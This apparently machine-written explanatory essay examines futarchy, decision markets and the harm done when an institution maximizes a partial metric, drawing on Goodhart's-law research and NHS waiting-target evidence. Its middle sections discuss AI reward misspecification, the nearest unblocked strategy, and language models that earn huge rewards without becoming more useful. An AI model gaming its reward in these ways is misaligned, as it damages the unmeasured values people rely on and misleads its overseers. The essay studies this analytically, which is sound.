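# Protecting unmeasured values in institutions that optimize a single metric

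## How a decision market chooses policies and what its metric leaves out

Futarchy is a proposed form of government in which elected representatives define a numerical measure of national welfare and betting markets choose the policies that will raise it. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first posted the underlying idea in April 1996, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). His fullest account is *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007), and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published his article of the same title in 2013.

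Hanson's proposal rests on three claims: democracies fail mainly because they do not gather information that somebody already has, speculative markets gather information better than any other institution, and we can tell afterward whether a nation was rich and happy or poor and miserable. To support the second claim, Hanson cites betting markets that were more accurate than major national polls in 451 of 596 comparisons on U.S. presidential elections, and markets that beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six times out of eight. The third claim is the one that matters for things people value but do not measure.

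Many institutions choose whatever raises one number, called the *metric*, and futarchy is the clearest example. An *unmeasured value* is something people care about that the metric counts badly or not at all. A school that aims to raise test scores also has a metric and unmeasured values, but its teachers can ignore the scores when following them would be foolish. In futarchy, a policy becomes law if the market prices favor it, and by default nobody can overrule them.

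### Called-off bets

A region might use average income per resident as its metric, scaled so that the present figure is 100. When someone proposes a rail link, the region opens two markets in an asset that will pay one dollar for each point of the metric. Trades in one market stand only if the region builds the link, and trades in the other stand only if it does not. Once the region decides, the exchange cancels every trade in the market whose condition was not met and refunds both sides.

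Suppose a trader expects average income to reach 103 if the rail link is built, and she buys the asset for $101 in the market that assumes the link. If the region builds the link and income is 103, she makes $2; if income is 99, she loses $2. If the region never builds it, she gets her $101 back. Because she and the other traders can gain or lose money only if the link is built, they need to consider only that case. The price therefore settles near their joint estimate of income with the link. If that price is $102 and the price in the market that assumes no link is $100, the traders expect average income to be two points higher with the link than without it.

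Hanson puts this in terms of expected values. Call welfare W, scaled to lie between zero and one, the new policy N and the status quo Q. An asset that pays $W if the nation adopts N is worth P(N) × E[W|N]: the chance of adoption times the average of W over the scenarios in which adoption happens. An asset that pays a flat $1 in the same event is worth P(N). Traders swap one asset for a fraction of the other, and the fraction they settle on is

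P(N) × E[W|N] / P(N) = E[W|N].

The price does not depend on the chance of adoption, so it can be meaningful even for a proposal that looks unlikely to pass. A second market gives E[W|Q] in the same way. A *decision market* is a betting market that estimates the metric with and without a policy so that people can compare the two estimates.

A separate objection to decision markets is that a price conditional on adopting a policy need not show the policy's effect. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this to the finding that people with high vitamin D are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low vitamin D. People with high vitamin D are also richer and thinner and smoke less, and randomized trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little. Dynomight's clearest example uses two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance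 of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that never does. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, but first they will reveal which kind B is. Traders can expect B to be flipped only if it always lands heads, so a bet that pays a dollar if B lands heads, and is cancelled if B isn't flipped, is worth close to a dollar, even though B is less likely than A to land heads given what traders know now. When Bolton Bailey ran the experiment, traders did bid B far above A. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts the arithmetic (he had raised the problem himself in a 1999 talk) but answers that the bias arises only when new information appears after the price is set and is then used in the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he proposes letting the market make the decision, letting insiders trade, reading the prices over a short announced period,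 and rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise have passed. Random rejection corrects the estimate for not adopting, but he concedes that the estimate for adopting could still be off, and he wants laboratory experiments. His answer works to the extent that a designer can keep new information from arriving between the price and the decision. Even with perfect causal estimates, though, the market would still leave out any value that its metric doesn't measure.

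### Hanson's basic rule

In the 2007 paper a proposal becomes law immediately, and overrides any conflicting law short of the constitution, when four conditions hold:

1. The policy is valid. It names a short window in which the market can approve it, and it makes clear what people must do, what happens if they do not, and which earlier policies it replaces. It violates no constitutional guarantee, and it does not substantially and systematically influence how anyone defines or measures welfare. Courts rule on all this.
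2. The market is valid, meaning that it meets the basic terms on who may bet, how much they may bring, and which assets and exchanges count.
3. The market clearly estimates that welfare, on today's definition, would be higher with the policy than without it.
4. No valid market clearly estimates that the policy would lower welfare on the definition that will be in force after a set delay, such as a year.

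The *margin* specifies how clearly a policy must beat the status quo before the institution adopts it. In Hanson's sample setting, the two prices must differ by at least twice the bid-ask spread in each market, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The bid-ask spread is the gap between the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell.

Traders can loosen these settings, because the basic rule also lets them approve a subordinate regime that works the same way on easier terms. If the basic rule required a price difference to last a year, traders could spend that year approving a regime that from then on required only a week. Unless the constitution forbids it, traders can also narrow a margin that a designer made wide for protection, whenever they expect a narrower one to raise the metric.

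Elected representatives define the metric and oversee its measurement. Agencies do the measuring, and Hanson would have several of them measure the same thing and use the median, to make corruption harder. A *proposer* writes a policy and submits it to the market. In the sample settings, anyone may do so for a fee of $100,000 and is paid ten times that amount if the policy passes. A proposer can therefore expect to profit if the chance of approval is better than one in ten. Neither the fee nor the reward depends on how the policy affects unmeasured values.

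A *trader* is whoever bets on the metric and so sets the prices, and the sample settings let anyone trade. Hanson observes that a single trader has little influence over policy and a great deal over his own winnings, so he does best by betting what he believes. The point of the remark was to reassure readers that rich traders would approve policies that hurt the rich. It applies just as well to a trader who swims in the river every morning: if she thinks that dirtier water will go with higher incomes, her money is best placed on higher incomes. (The incentive to bet honestly has gaps of its own. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by bringing about the worse choice.)

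### Decision markets in 2026

Hanson calls futarchy an "as yet untried form of government" on his web page *Futarchy*, and he says in *My Best Idea* that trials of decision markets began only in the last few years. The most advanced trials are in cryptocurrency, among decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). In most DAOs, members vote on proposals much as shareholders do in a public company, according to Weiss (2026) in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*. Some DAOs have replaced the vote with a market. Galaxy, which invests in crypto, counts $50.5 million under the control of decision markets across 22 DAOs in *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* (October 2026). That sum is small for an industry in which ordinary prediction markets trade billions of dollars a month, according to *Mantic Monday*.

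The best-known platform is MetaDAO, which started in November 2023. BTC-ECHO's *Der META-Token im Investment-Check* explains that MetaDAO opens two markets for each decision, and its software carries out the proposal if the price is higher in the market that assumes approval. The test is whether the proposal adds value for token holders. However, according to Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing*, any three of six key-holders can together remove or cancel a proposal. A DAO's members may also have less say over the metric than Hanson's voters would. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that a handful of people might decide the question and the values built into it, even if members approve the result in a routine vote.

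### Five proposals for one region

The region with the rail link uses income as its only metric. Its residents also value the quality of their river, their freedom to assemble, and the care of frail people, which the metric omits. The table gives the changes that each of five proposals would cause. Each value has its own notional scale, and a point on one scale has no fixed worth on another. An all-knowing observer could fill in the columns for river, assembly and care, but the region cannot because nobody is measuring them.

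| Proposal | Metric (now 100) | River | Assembly | Care | Price if adopted | Metric alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Rail link | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 102 | approve |
| B. Looser discharge permits | +3 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 103 | approve |
| C. Closing low-rent housing so that poorer residents leave | +4 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 104 | approve |
| D. Protest ban at the port | +2.5 | 0 | −30 | 0 | 102.5 | approve |
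| E. School repairs | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | +2 | 100.5 | approve |

The prices assume that traders forecast perfectly, so any problems come from the metric rather than the betting. Each proposal is compared against the same price of 100. If the region also has no bill of rights, no later-definition veto and no margin, all five proposals pass. If their effects add, average income rises by 12 points, while the river loses 20, assembly 30 and care 3.

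The proposals do different kinds of harm. Looser permits and the protest ban make people richer, but they also do harm that the metric only partly captures. If the dirty river drives away paying anglers, for example, the +3 already accounts for the lost money, but not for the benefits of a clean river that never show up as income. Closing the low-rent housing makes nobody richer. Suppose a tenth of the residents have incomes of 64 on the region's scale and the other nine-tenths average 104, so the overall average is 100. When the poorer tenth moves away, the average rises to 104, even though nobody's income has risen. This is *metric gaming*, which means raising the metric without raising what it was meant to stand for, and this proposal has the best price of the five.

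School repairs, the only proposal that helps an unmeasured value, ranks last. It would also be the first rejected if the region set a minimum margin for approval. With bid-ask spreads of 0.3 points, Hanson's sample setting would put that margin at 0.6 points, which would block the repairs and let the other four proposals through.

Hanson suggests a broader metric, an improved GDP that could include lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness. He sees no reason to leave out anything important merely because the available measures of it are noisy. He also grants that traders would favor policies that widen the error between measured and real welfare as readily as policies that raise welfare itself. A broader metric would omit fewer values, but any it still omitted would be in the same position as the river.

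Four more terms help describe what a designer might do about these omissions. A *side constraint* is a limit on what the institution may do, however much a policy would raise the metric. For example, a guaranteed right of assembly would stop the protest ban whether it scored +2.5 or +250. A *veto body* is a court, office or chamber that can block a policy the market has approved. An *auxiliary indicator* is a measure of an omitted value that is used to detect damage and that nobody is rewarded for improving, such as a count of fish below the outfall that doesn't affect any official's pay. *Optimization strength* is how thoroughly the institution searches for high-metric policies and how firmly it acts on what it finds. A region that looks at five thousand proposals a year optimizes more strongly than one that looks at five.

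In work on artificial intelligence, *reward misspecification* means giving an AI system a reward that differs from what its designers want, much as the region's income figure differs from what its residents want. The *nearest unblocked strategy*, a term from the same field, is the permitted action most like a forbidden one, which an optimizer chooses once the original is forbidden. For example, if the region outlaws looser discharge permits, a proposer can leave the permits unchanged and submit a plan to halve the number of river inspectors.

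## Why maximizing a partial measure harms what it omits

Leaving a value out of a metric becomes dangerous when raising the metric uses up something that the value also depends on. Some omissions are harmless. For example, a region whose residents love long summer evenings can leave them out of its metric, because no policy can change their length.

### One budget, four goods

Suppose the region has 100 units of money to divide among roads, a port, the river and care for frail people. True welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit spent on a good adds less to welfare than the one before it. The metric counts only the roads and the port. The table shows what happens as the region moves money toward those two.

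| Roads | Port | River | Care | Metric | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 13.4 | 17.9 |
| 49 | 49 | 1 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing raises the metric by 41% and lowers welfare by 29%. Most of the harm comes late. Moving the first 20 units produces 44% of the total gain in the metric and only 7% of the total loss in welfare. Moving the last two units adds 0.14 to the metric and lowers welfare by almost 1.9 points, nearly a third of the total loss. A decision market with no margin would still approve that last transfer because it raises the metric.

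In the bottom row, the metric matches true welfare exactly because river spending and care, which the metric omitted and which made up half of welfare at the start, have fallen to zero. An auditor who checked the metric's accuracy only in the final year would pass it.

The region in the table starts from the best possible split, so every transfer lowers welfare. If an earlier government had spent 10 each on roads and the port and 40 each on the river and care, the metric would start at 6.3 and welfare at 19.0. Optimizing would then raise welfare to 20 before lowering it to 14.1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the range in which raising the proxy lowers the true reward, and here that range begins only once all four goods have 25. The first years of a new institution can therefore go well by anyone's standard and still be of little help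 in predicting the later ones.

Using square roots also limits the penalty for neglecting a good entirely. A region that spends nothing on the river or on care still has a welfare of 14.1 from its roads. If welfare were the sum of logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as spending on either omitted good approached zero, which is closer to how people regard clean drinking water.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

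Economists studied this problem in contracts before computer scientists studied it in rewards. Contracts omit some terms partly because those terms would cost too much to enforce. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, argues that rewards for AI systems have gaps for similar reasons, and that designers should plan for those gaps to be permanent.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the harm that can follow when a measure omits some of what a person values. In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are all in use, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum level. A robot receives a formula that rewards fewer than L of the attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise the formula's value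 for as long as it can.

If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This is why the river and care both end at zero in the table.

Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, since some floors are tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. First, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states where the person's utility is at least u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any level of utility, if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, full optimization ends below that level, whichever attributes the formula rewards.

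Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a common situation that meets the compactness condition. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility that one more unit adds, divided by the resources it uses. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows, utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute always uses resources at or above some minimum rate. Their example is a website that ranks content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they reward only the first two. Utility rises for a while and then falls, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

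The theorem doesn't imply that every omission is ruinous. In the four-goods budget, the floors are at zero and the loss stops at 5.9 points. The model also assumes that the robot eventually maximizes its score. A region that considers five proposals a year may stay far from that maximum, and if it has a lot of waste to cut, it can raise its metric for years without taking anything from the river.

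Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the metric is a gain in utility. They admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and partly unknown. It can also block improvements. For example, a region that froze river and care spending at 40 each would stay at a welfare of 19.0 and never reach 20. The other remedy is to keep revising the formula to reward whatever currently has the highest sensitivity. This works near the current state if the robot moves slowly compared with the revisions and never wastes resources. If the robot might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its score, only switching it off at once guarantees against loss.

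Later work links the risk to the optimizer's capability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent reached them, as futarchy's metric normally does. Their threshold for catastrophe lies between the useless but mild result of acting with no knowledge of the world or of what people want, and the much worse result of expertly pursuing a goal unrelated to what people want. They argue that in a complex enough world, a capable enough agent with a fixed objective tends to end below this threshold unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random or simple behavior is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount produces good outcomes. Their agent knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies,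 whereas a decision market can only choose among the proposals people submit. More proposals and better forecasts would narrow that difference.

### Errors in the metric

The four goods compete by construction. Sometimes a metric is merely inaccurate, and then the harm depends on the pattern of its errors. Goodhart's law, as the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rephrased it, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this is true. They write

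M = G + ξ,

where M is a policy's score on the metric, G is its true worth and ξ is the error. They then ask what happens to G among the policies with the highest M as the selection gets stricter. In most of their cases the error is unrelated to true worth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. The table combines results from both papers.

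| True worth | Error | Related? | True worth under ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | No | Keeps rising |
| Between fixed limits | Exponential | No | Rises, then levels off |
| Between fixed limits | Power law | No | Rises, then falls back to the average of all policies |
| Exponential, never below zero | Power law, with large errors where worth is low | Yes | Falls to its minimum |
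| No lower limit | Power law, with a heavier tail where worth is lower | Yes | Falls without limit |

Majka and El-Mhamdi call the effect *benign* when the metric stops being informative among the top policies but their true worth keeps rising toward its maximum. The effect is *weak* when true worth levels off below its maximum, and *strong* when true worth falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "strong" more loosely, for any case in which higher scores go with lower worth among the top policies. The effect is benign when true worth and the metric's error follow independent bell curves. For example, if true worth has a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, the average worth of the selected policies rises by about 0.8 points for each point that the selection threshold rises.

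A power law is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. Errors ten times the usual size practically never happen with a bell curve, but they occasionally do with a power law, as do even larger ones. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, errors that exceed 10 average nearly 17. With such errors, a policy that comes out on top under strict selection is probably there because of its error. All four points of the region's top-priced proposal, closing low-rent housing, came from error.

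El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the correlation between the metric and true worth across all policies, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire. By this rule, even a correlation of 0.9 allows a designer to select only about the top half of policies. Selecting the top 14% takes a correlation of 0.99, and selecting the top 1% takes 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious. In a case where true worth was also heavy-tailed, selection became harmful only at around the top one in four million policies, while the rule's limit was one in 256. Futarchy's basic rule isn't very selective, since it approves everything that clears the margin. Most of the selection happens earlier, when proposers look for ideas that will score well.

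As long as the metric's errors are unrelated to true worth, the worst result in the table is no worse than choosing policies at random. That no longer holds when the river and the port compete for resources, because a transfer to the port both raises the metric's error and lowers welfare. Checking the metric against ordinary policies may not reveal the problem. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the errors average zero and have the same spread at every level of true worth, but the harm is still unlimited because the worst policies have the most extreme errors.

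El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to one user for 100 rounds. Her taste drifted toward whatever she had already seen, and the measure used to choose among programs greatly underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure gave her a satisfaction of 986, while the best version for her gave 56,539. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling, but a government's policies likewise change the people and places that it measures.

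Research on training AI systems has found a similar dividing line. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes optimization going from useless to harmful as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied language models trained on a reward learned from human feedback, with a penalty for diverging far from the original model. If errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty allows the model to become arbitrarily useful. But some models can receive enormous rewards while being no more useful than the original when errors are heavy-tailed. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, though they warn that future ones may not be.

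A designer with records of a few dozen past policies can't tell which kind of error the metric has, because the errors that matter most are too rare to have appeared. She can learn more by asking how a policy might raise the metric while making something else worse.

### Hidden effort

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who decides how to divide effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying for the measurable tasks draws effort away from the others.

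Suppose a teacher divides 40 hours a week between preparing pupils for a test and encouraging their curiosity, and each activity produces value equal to the square root of the hours she spends on it. On a flat salary she has no financial reason to favor either, so she splits her time evenly and produces 8.9 units of value. If her school pays a large enough bonus for test scores, she spends all 40 hours on the test, and the total falls to 6.3. Hanson accepts the practical conclusion that when important outcomes are hard to measure, a flat salary can be better than paying only for the ones that are easy to measure.

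The school could try to pay for curiosity as well, using some rough measure of it. But the teacher's pay would then swing for reasons beyond her control, and most people dislike that kind of risk. Hanson answers that traders are close to indifferent to risk and exert no hidden effort that matters when they make their estimates. A noisy measure therefore does little damage in a decision market. Suppose a plan would improve a city center by two points, and the official score is equally likely to come out ten points too high or ten too low. The average score is still two points higher with the plan, and traders estimate the average. Hanson would therefore include noisy measures in the metric. To capture the beauty and comfort of city centers, for example, he would have many independent commissions rank centers around the world and put the median ranking into each city's welfare measure.

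The example of the four goods supports him. If the metric gave the river and care only half their true weight, maximizing it would split the budget 40, 40, 10 and 10, and welfare would be 19.0 instead of 14.1. Even with a fifth of their true weight, welfare would be 16.6. A designer who leaves out a value because she can't decide its exact weight is usually making a mistake.

However, Hanson's reply covers only traders, and a proposer does exert hidden effort. She can spend a month looking for a way to raise incomes that spares the river, or looking for another half point of income, and nobody sees which drafts she threw away. She earns the same reward either way, so the month spent on sparing the river gains her nothing unless the metric covers the river. Her position is the same as the teacher's, except that she has no flat salary.

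The officials who carry out an approved policy also divide their effort among tasks. If the region judges them by the metric, they have the same incentives as the teacher. The evidence from hospitals and schools is mostly about people in their position.

The reply also works only if some measure rises and falls with the value, at least on average. There may be no such measure for trust between neighbors or the dignity of people in care. The region could still ask a commission for a score, but traders would then bet on what the commission will report. If repainting the buildings along the commissioners' route is a cheaper way to raise a beauty score than improving the city, proposers will submit plans to repaint them.

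Hanson admits that decisions would magnify measurement errors, and that a crude measure might do more harm the easier it is for policies to push those errors in a consistent direction. This limits his case for noisy measures, because random errors cancel out in a trader's estimate, but an error that a policy can push upward raises the price.

He offers two defenses. The first is that businesses have long faced the same problem in rewarding chief executives, plant managers and salespeople, and often seem to manage it. But a business usually has a manager who can refuse a bonus for an obvious trick, and futarchy by default gives nobody that power over an approved policy. The second is that any government that learns from crude statistics risks increasing their errors. That is true, and it means futarchy should be compared with a legislature that watches GDP, not with a perfect judge of welfare.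 Still, a legislature can set the statistics aside when a policy looks cruel or absurd, so it optimizes them less strongly.

### Judging an omitted value

For each value that the metric leaves out, a designer should ask whether it competes with the metric for the same resources, such as money, land, working hours or legal permission. The port gains from a protest ban because protesters and cargo need the same road. Other values tend to rise with the metric, as dental health might rise with income, and are safer to omit as long as they do. The answer can change over time. A region that overspends on its river can move some of that money elsewhere and be better off, until the river becomes the scarcer good. The designer can estimate how much the metric would gain from taking the next unit of a resource away from the omitted value, and how much residents would miss that unit.

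She should also ask whether policy can affect the value. A one-sentence law can end residents' freedom to assemble directly, and a permit fee that few groups can pay can end it indirectly. If no proposal could plausibly affect a value, the metric can omit it even if people care about it deeply.

Finally, she should ask whether the loss is reversible, and how soon anyone could reverse it. Hanson concedes that elected representatives may correct a faulty welfare definition too slowly to prevent harm from decisions that are hard to undo. His veto based on next year's definition helps only if traders foresee the fault in time. In the extreme case, a policy might destroy the society itself, and nobody could then collect on a bet. If that danger is large enough to matter, he would include estimates of it in the metric. Smaller losses vary in how easily people can undo them. Fish may return a few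 years after the region tightens its discharge permits. A protest ban is legally easy to repeal, but it takes away one of the main ways people could ask for its repeal. Changing the metric the following year can't help a frail resident who has already died for lack of care.

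## What waiting-time targets and school tests did to unmeasured quality

Governments have judged hospital managers by waiting times and teachers by test scores for decades, so there is evidence on what happens to work that these targets don't measure.

When a target improves a measured result, the service may have improved. Staff may also have moved effort from unmeasured work to measured work, changed whom they serve so that difficult cases no longer count, or falsified the records. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) argue that a ministry that sees only that a target was met can't tell real success from neglect of unmeasured work or falsified data.

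### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) provides most health care in Britain, free to patients. In 2000 the government in England announced that by March 2001 nobody should wait more than 18 months for admission to hospital for non-emergency treatment. It then tightened the limit in steps, to six months by the end of 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, as the Office of Health Economics recounts in *You Don’t Always Get What You Want*. From 2001 the Department of Health also gave each hospital trust (the body that runs one or more hospitals) a public star rating, which condensed about 50 measures into one score. Under this system, which critics called "targets and terror," managers could lose their jobs over a bad rating, while a good one gave them more independence.

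The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department, and by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. At the end of March 2003, official figures showed almost nobody in England waiting more than 12 months for admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Some of the reported gains were not real. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" longer times to bring them under the limit. Normally the number of responses falls gradually with each extra minute, but in these trusts it spiked at eight minutes. Trusts also defined "life-threatening" differently, applying it to anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of emergency calls. Auditors spot-checked 41 hospital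 trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three and reporting errors at 19.

Patients' accounts also differed from the official figures. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had. This 19-point gap shows how much the result can depend on who reports the time, but it is not a measure of fraud, because patients may misremember.

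Other hospitals kept accurate records but controlled which patients were counted. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. There were also anecdotal reports that after surgeons' death rates became public, surgeons avoided high-risk patients. These patients often stand to gain the most from surgery, but with a typical death rate of about 2%, one extra death can make a surgeon's figures for the year much worse.

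The worst harm that Bevan and Hood described came from shifting effort from unmeasured work to measured work. One large hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that figure is probably too low. Omitted values are vulnerable when they compete with measured ones for resources, as happened here because new and returning patients needed the same doctors and clinic hours.

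In the inquiries that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organizations had gamed a target. Nobody audited the data systematically, so these percentages depend on where inspectors looked. They also count organizations rather than injuries, so a trust that shaved a minute off its recorded ambulance times counts the same as one that delayed care until patients went blind.

### The comparison with Scotland

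Scotland had the same health policy as England until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service and chose not to adopt the English targets. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) uses Scotland as a comparison group. It measures how much each outcome changed in England between the late 1990s and 2000–2004, then subtracts the change in Scotland over the same period to remove any trend the two countries shared. The table shows the remaining differences.

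| Outcome | Change in England relative to Scotland |
|---|---|
| Average wait for non-emergency admission | 13 days shorter |
| Wait at the 90th percentile | 55 days shorter |
| Wait at the 10th percentile | About 1 day longer |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% more |
| Emergency admissions | No significant change |
| Average length of stay | No significant change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower, against an average of 1.7% |
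| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower, against an average of 15.8% |
| Deaths within 30 days, emergency admissions | No significant change |

The fall in long waits seems real. In a companion paper, *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), the same team found that the estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed that England had reduced long waits relative to Scotland.

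The fall in deaths is harder to credit to the targets. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals by how much pressure the targets put on them. They measured pressure as the share of patients on a hospital's waiting list who would exceed the target wait within three months unless the hospital treated them first. If the targets had saved lives, death rates should have fallen most in the hospitals under the most pressure. The team found no significant link between pressure and any measure of mortality they used, so something else that changed in England but not in Scotland may explain the lower death rates. They also found no sign that pressure raised mortality, as critics had feared.

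Pressure did change how hospitals managed their lists. For each extra percentage point of patients at risk of breaking the target, hospitals admitted just under 1% more people, suspended about 2% more from the list and removed nearly 3% more. Suspension stopped the count of a patient's waiting time, and removal took the patient out of the waiting statistics. Some of the removed patients had recovered, died or gone elsewhere for treatment, so removing them kept the list accurate. Propper and colleagues conclude that the practice was either better management or too rare to affect overall outcomes. They acknowledge that their quality measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, and that some of the removed patients may never have received hospital treatment.

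This limit helps reconcile the Scottish comparison with the eye clinic. Neither blindness nor a missed follow-up appointment counts as a death or an admission, so all 25 patients could have lost their sight without changing a number in the table. A designer who checks only mortality for signs of damage will miss most of the other harms patients fear. Still, the comparison is evidence against the view that targets change only the figures. Bevan had documented the gaming, but in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (*British Medical Journal*, 2009), he answered no and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care.

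### The four-hour emergency target

From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95% in November 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) covers 24.7 million visits to 184 departments between April 2011 and March 2013. The study had no comparison group, because the target applied to every hospital in England and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before it began.

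Gruber and colleagues estimated the target's effect from the distribution of waiting times. Far more patients left just before four hours than a smooth curve would predict. The researchers set aside visits that lasted between 180 and 400 minutes, fitted a curve to the rest and used it to estimate how long the excluded patients would have waited without the target. On average, affected patients spent 21 fewer minutes in the department. Those who left before four hours but would have stayed longer without the target spent 59 fewer minutes there.

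Gruber and colleagues then tested whether the target changed patients' treatment and survival. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so if some of them leave before the four-hour mark instead, the group leaving by then looks sicker even if nobody's treatment changes. The researchers estimated this shift and subtracted it. After this adjustment, deaths among affected patients were 14% lower within 30 days and 3% lower after a year.

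The target also distorted medical decisions. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more people to wards. The extra admissions were apparently made to meet the target, since those patients received little treatment on the wards. Government payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients to test whether the extra admissions could have saved the lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients with more and less severe conditions, and the reduction in deaths also differed between them. Ward crowding affected how many extra patients doctors admitted but made little difference to deaths. This suggests that faster care, rather than admission, saved the lives, though according to VoxEU's summary of the study, the crowding comparison doesn't establish cause. A later study of more than five million patients in England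 also fits the faster-care explanation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*.

The 14% figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that the patients whom staff hurried through were typical of those who would otherwise have waited more than four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this with characteristics that a target can't change, such as age, and found little difference. The second is that the target didn't affect patients outside the window from 180 to 400 minutes. If a doctor left a patient who had waited one hour to treat another who had waited three hours and fifty minutes, the estimate could miss harm to the first patient. Gruber and colleagues offer evidence against such switching, but a study with a comparison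 group would have tested it more directly.

Bevan and Hood had listed the cluster of patients at four hours among the signs of gaming. Gruber and colleagues found a similar cluster, checked the recorded times for suspicious final digits, and estimated that hospitals had miscoded fewer than 1% of visits. Most of the patients in their cluster really had left earlier, and they were more likely to survive. A spike at a threshold shows that people are responding to the target, but only patients' outcomes can show whether the response helped them.

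### Mid Staffordshire

National averages can hide terrible care at one hospital. Between 2005 and 2009, patients at Stafford Hospital lay in soiled bedclothes, got no help eating, and could not reach their drinking water. Robert Francis, a barrister, led two inquiries into the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, which ran the hospital, and reported in 2010 and 2013. He concluded that the trust had put meeting national waiting targets, balancing its budget and gaining foundation status (which brought more independence from the government) ahead of acceptable care.

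A nurse told the inquiry that colleagues in the emergency department had falsified waiting times to avoid breaking the four-hour target. Newspapers reported that poor care had caused between 400 and 1,200 deaths, but Francis judged it unsafe to infer any particular number of avoidable deaths from the mortality statistics.

The inquiry is a case report with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the targets, the budget and the bid for foundation status each contributed to the harm. It is useful for its description of the damage. Help with meals, clean sheets and a glass of water within reach all take nurses' time, and a waiting-time target measures none of them. A board could cause this neglect without intending to, by rewarding other things and cutting staff to save money.

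### Targets in 2025 and 2026

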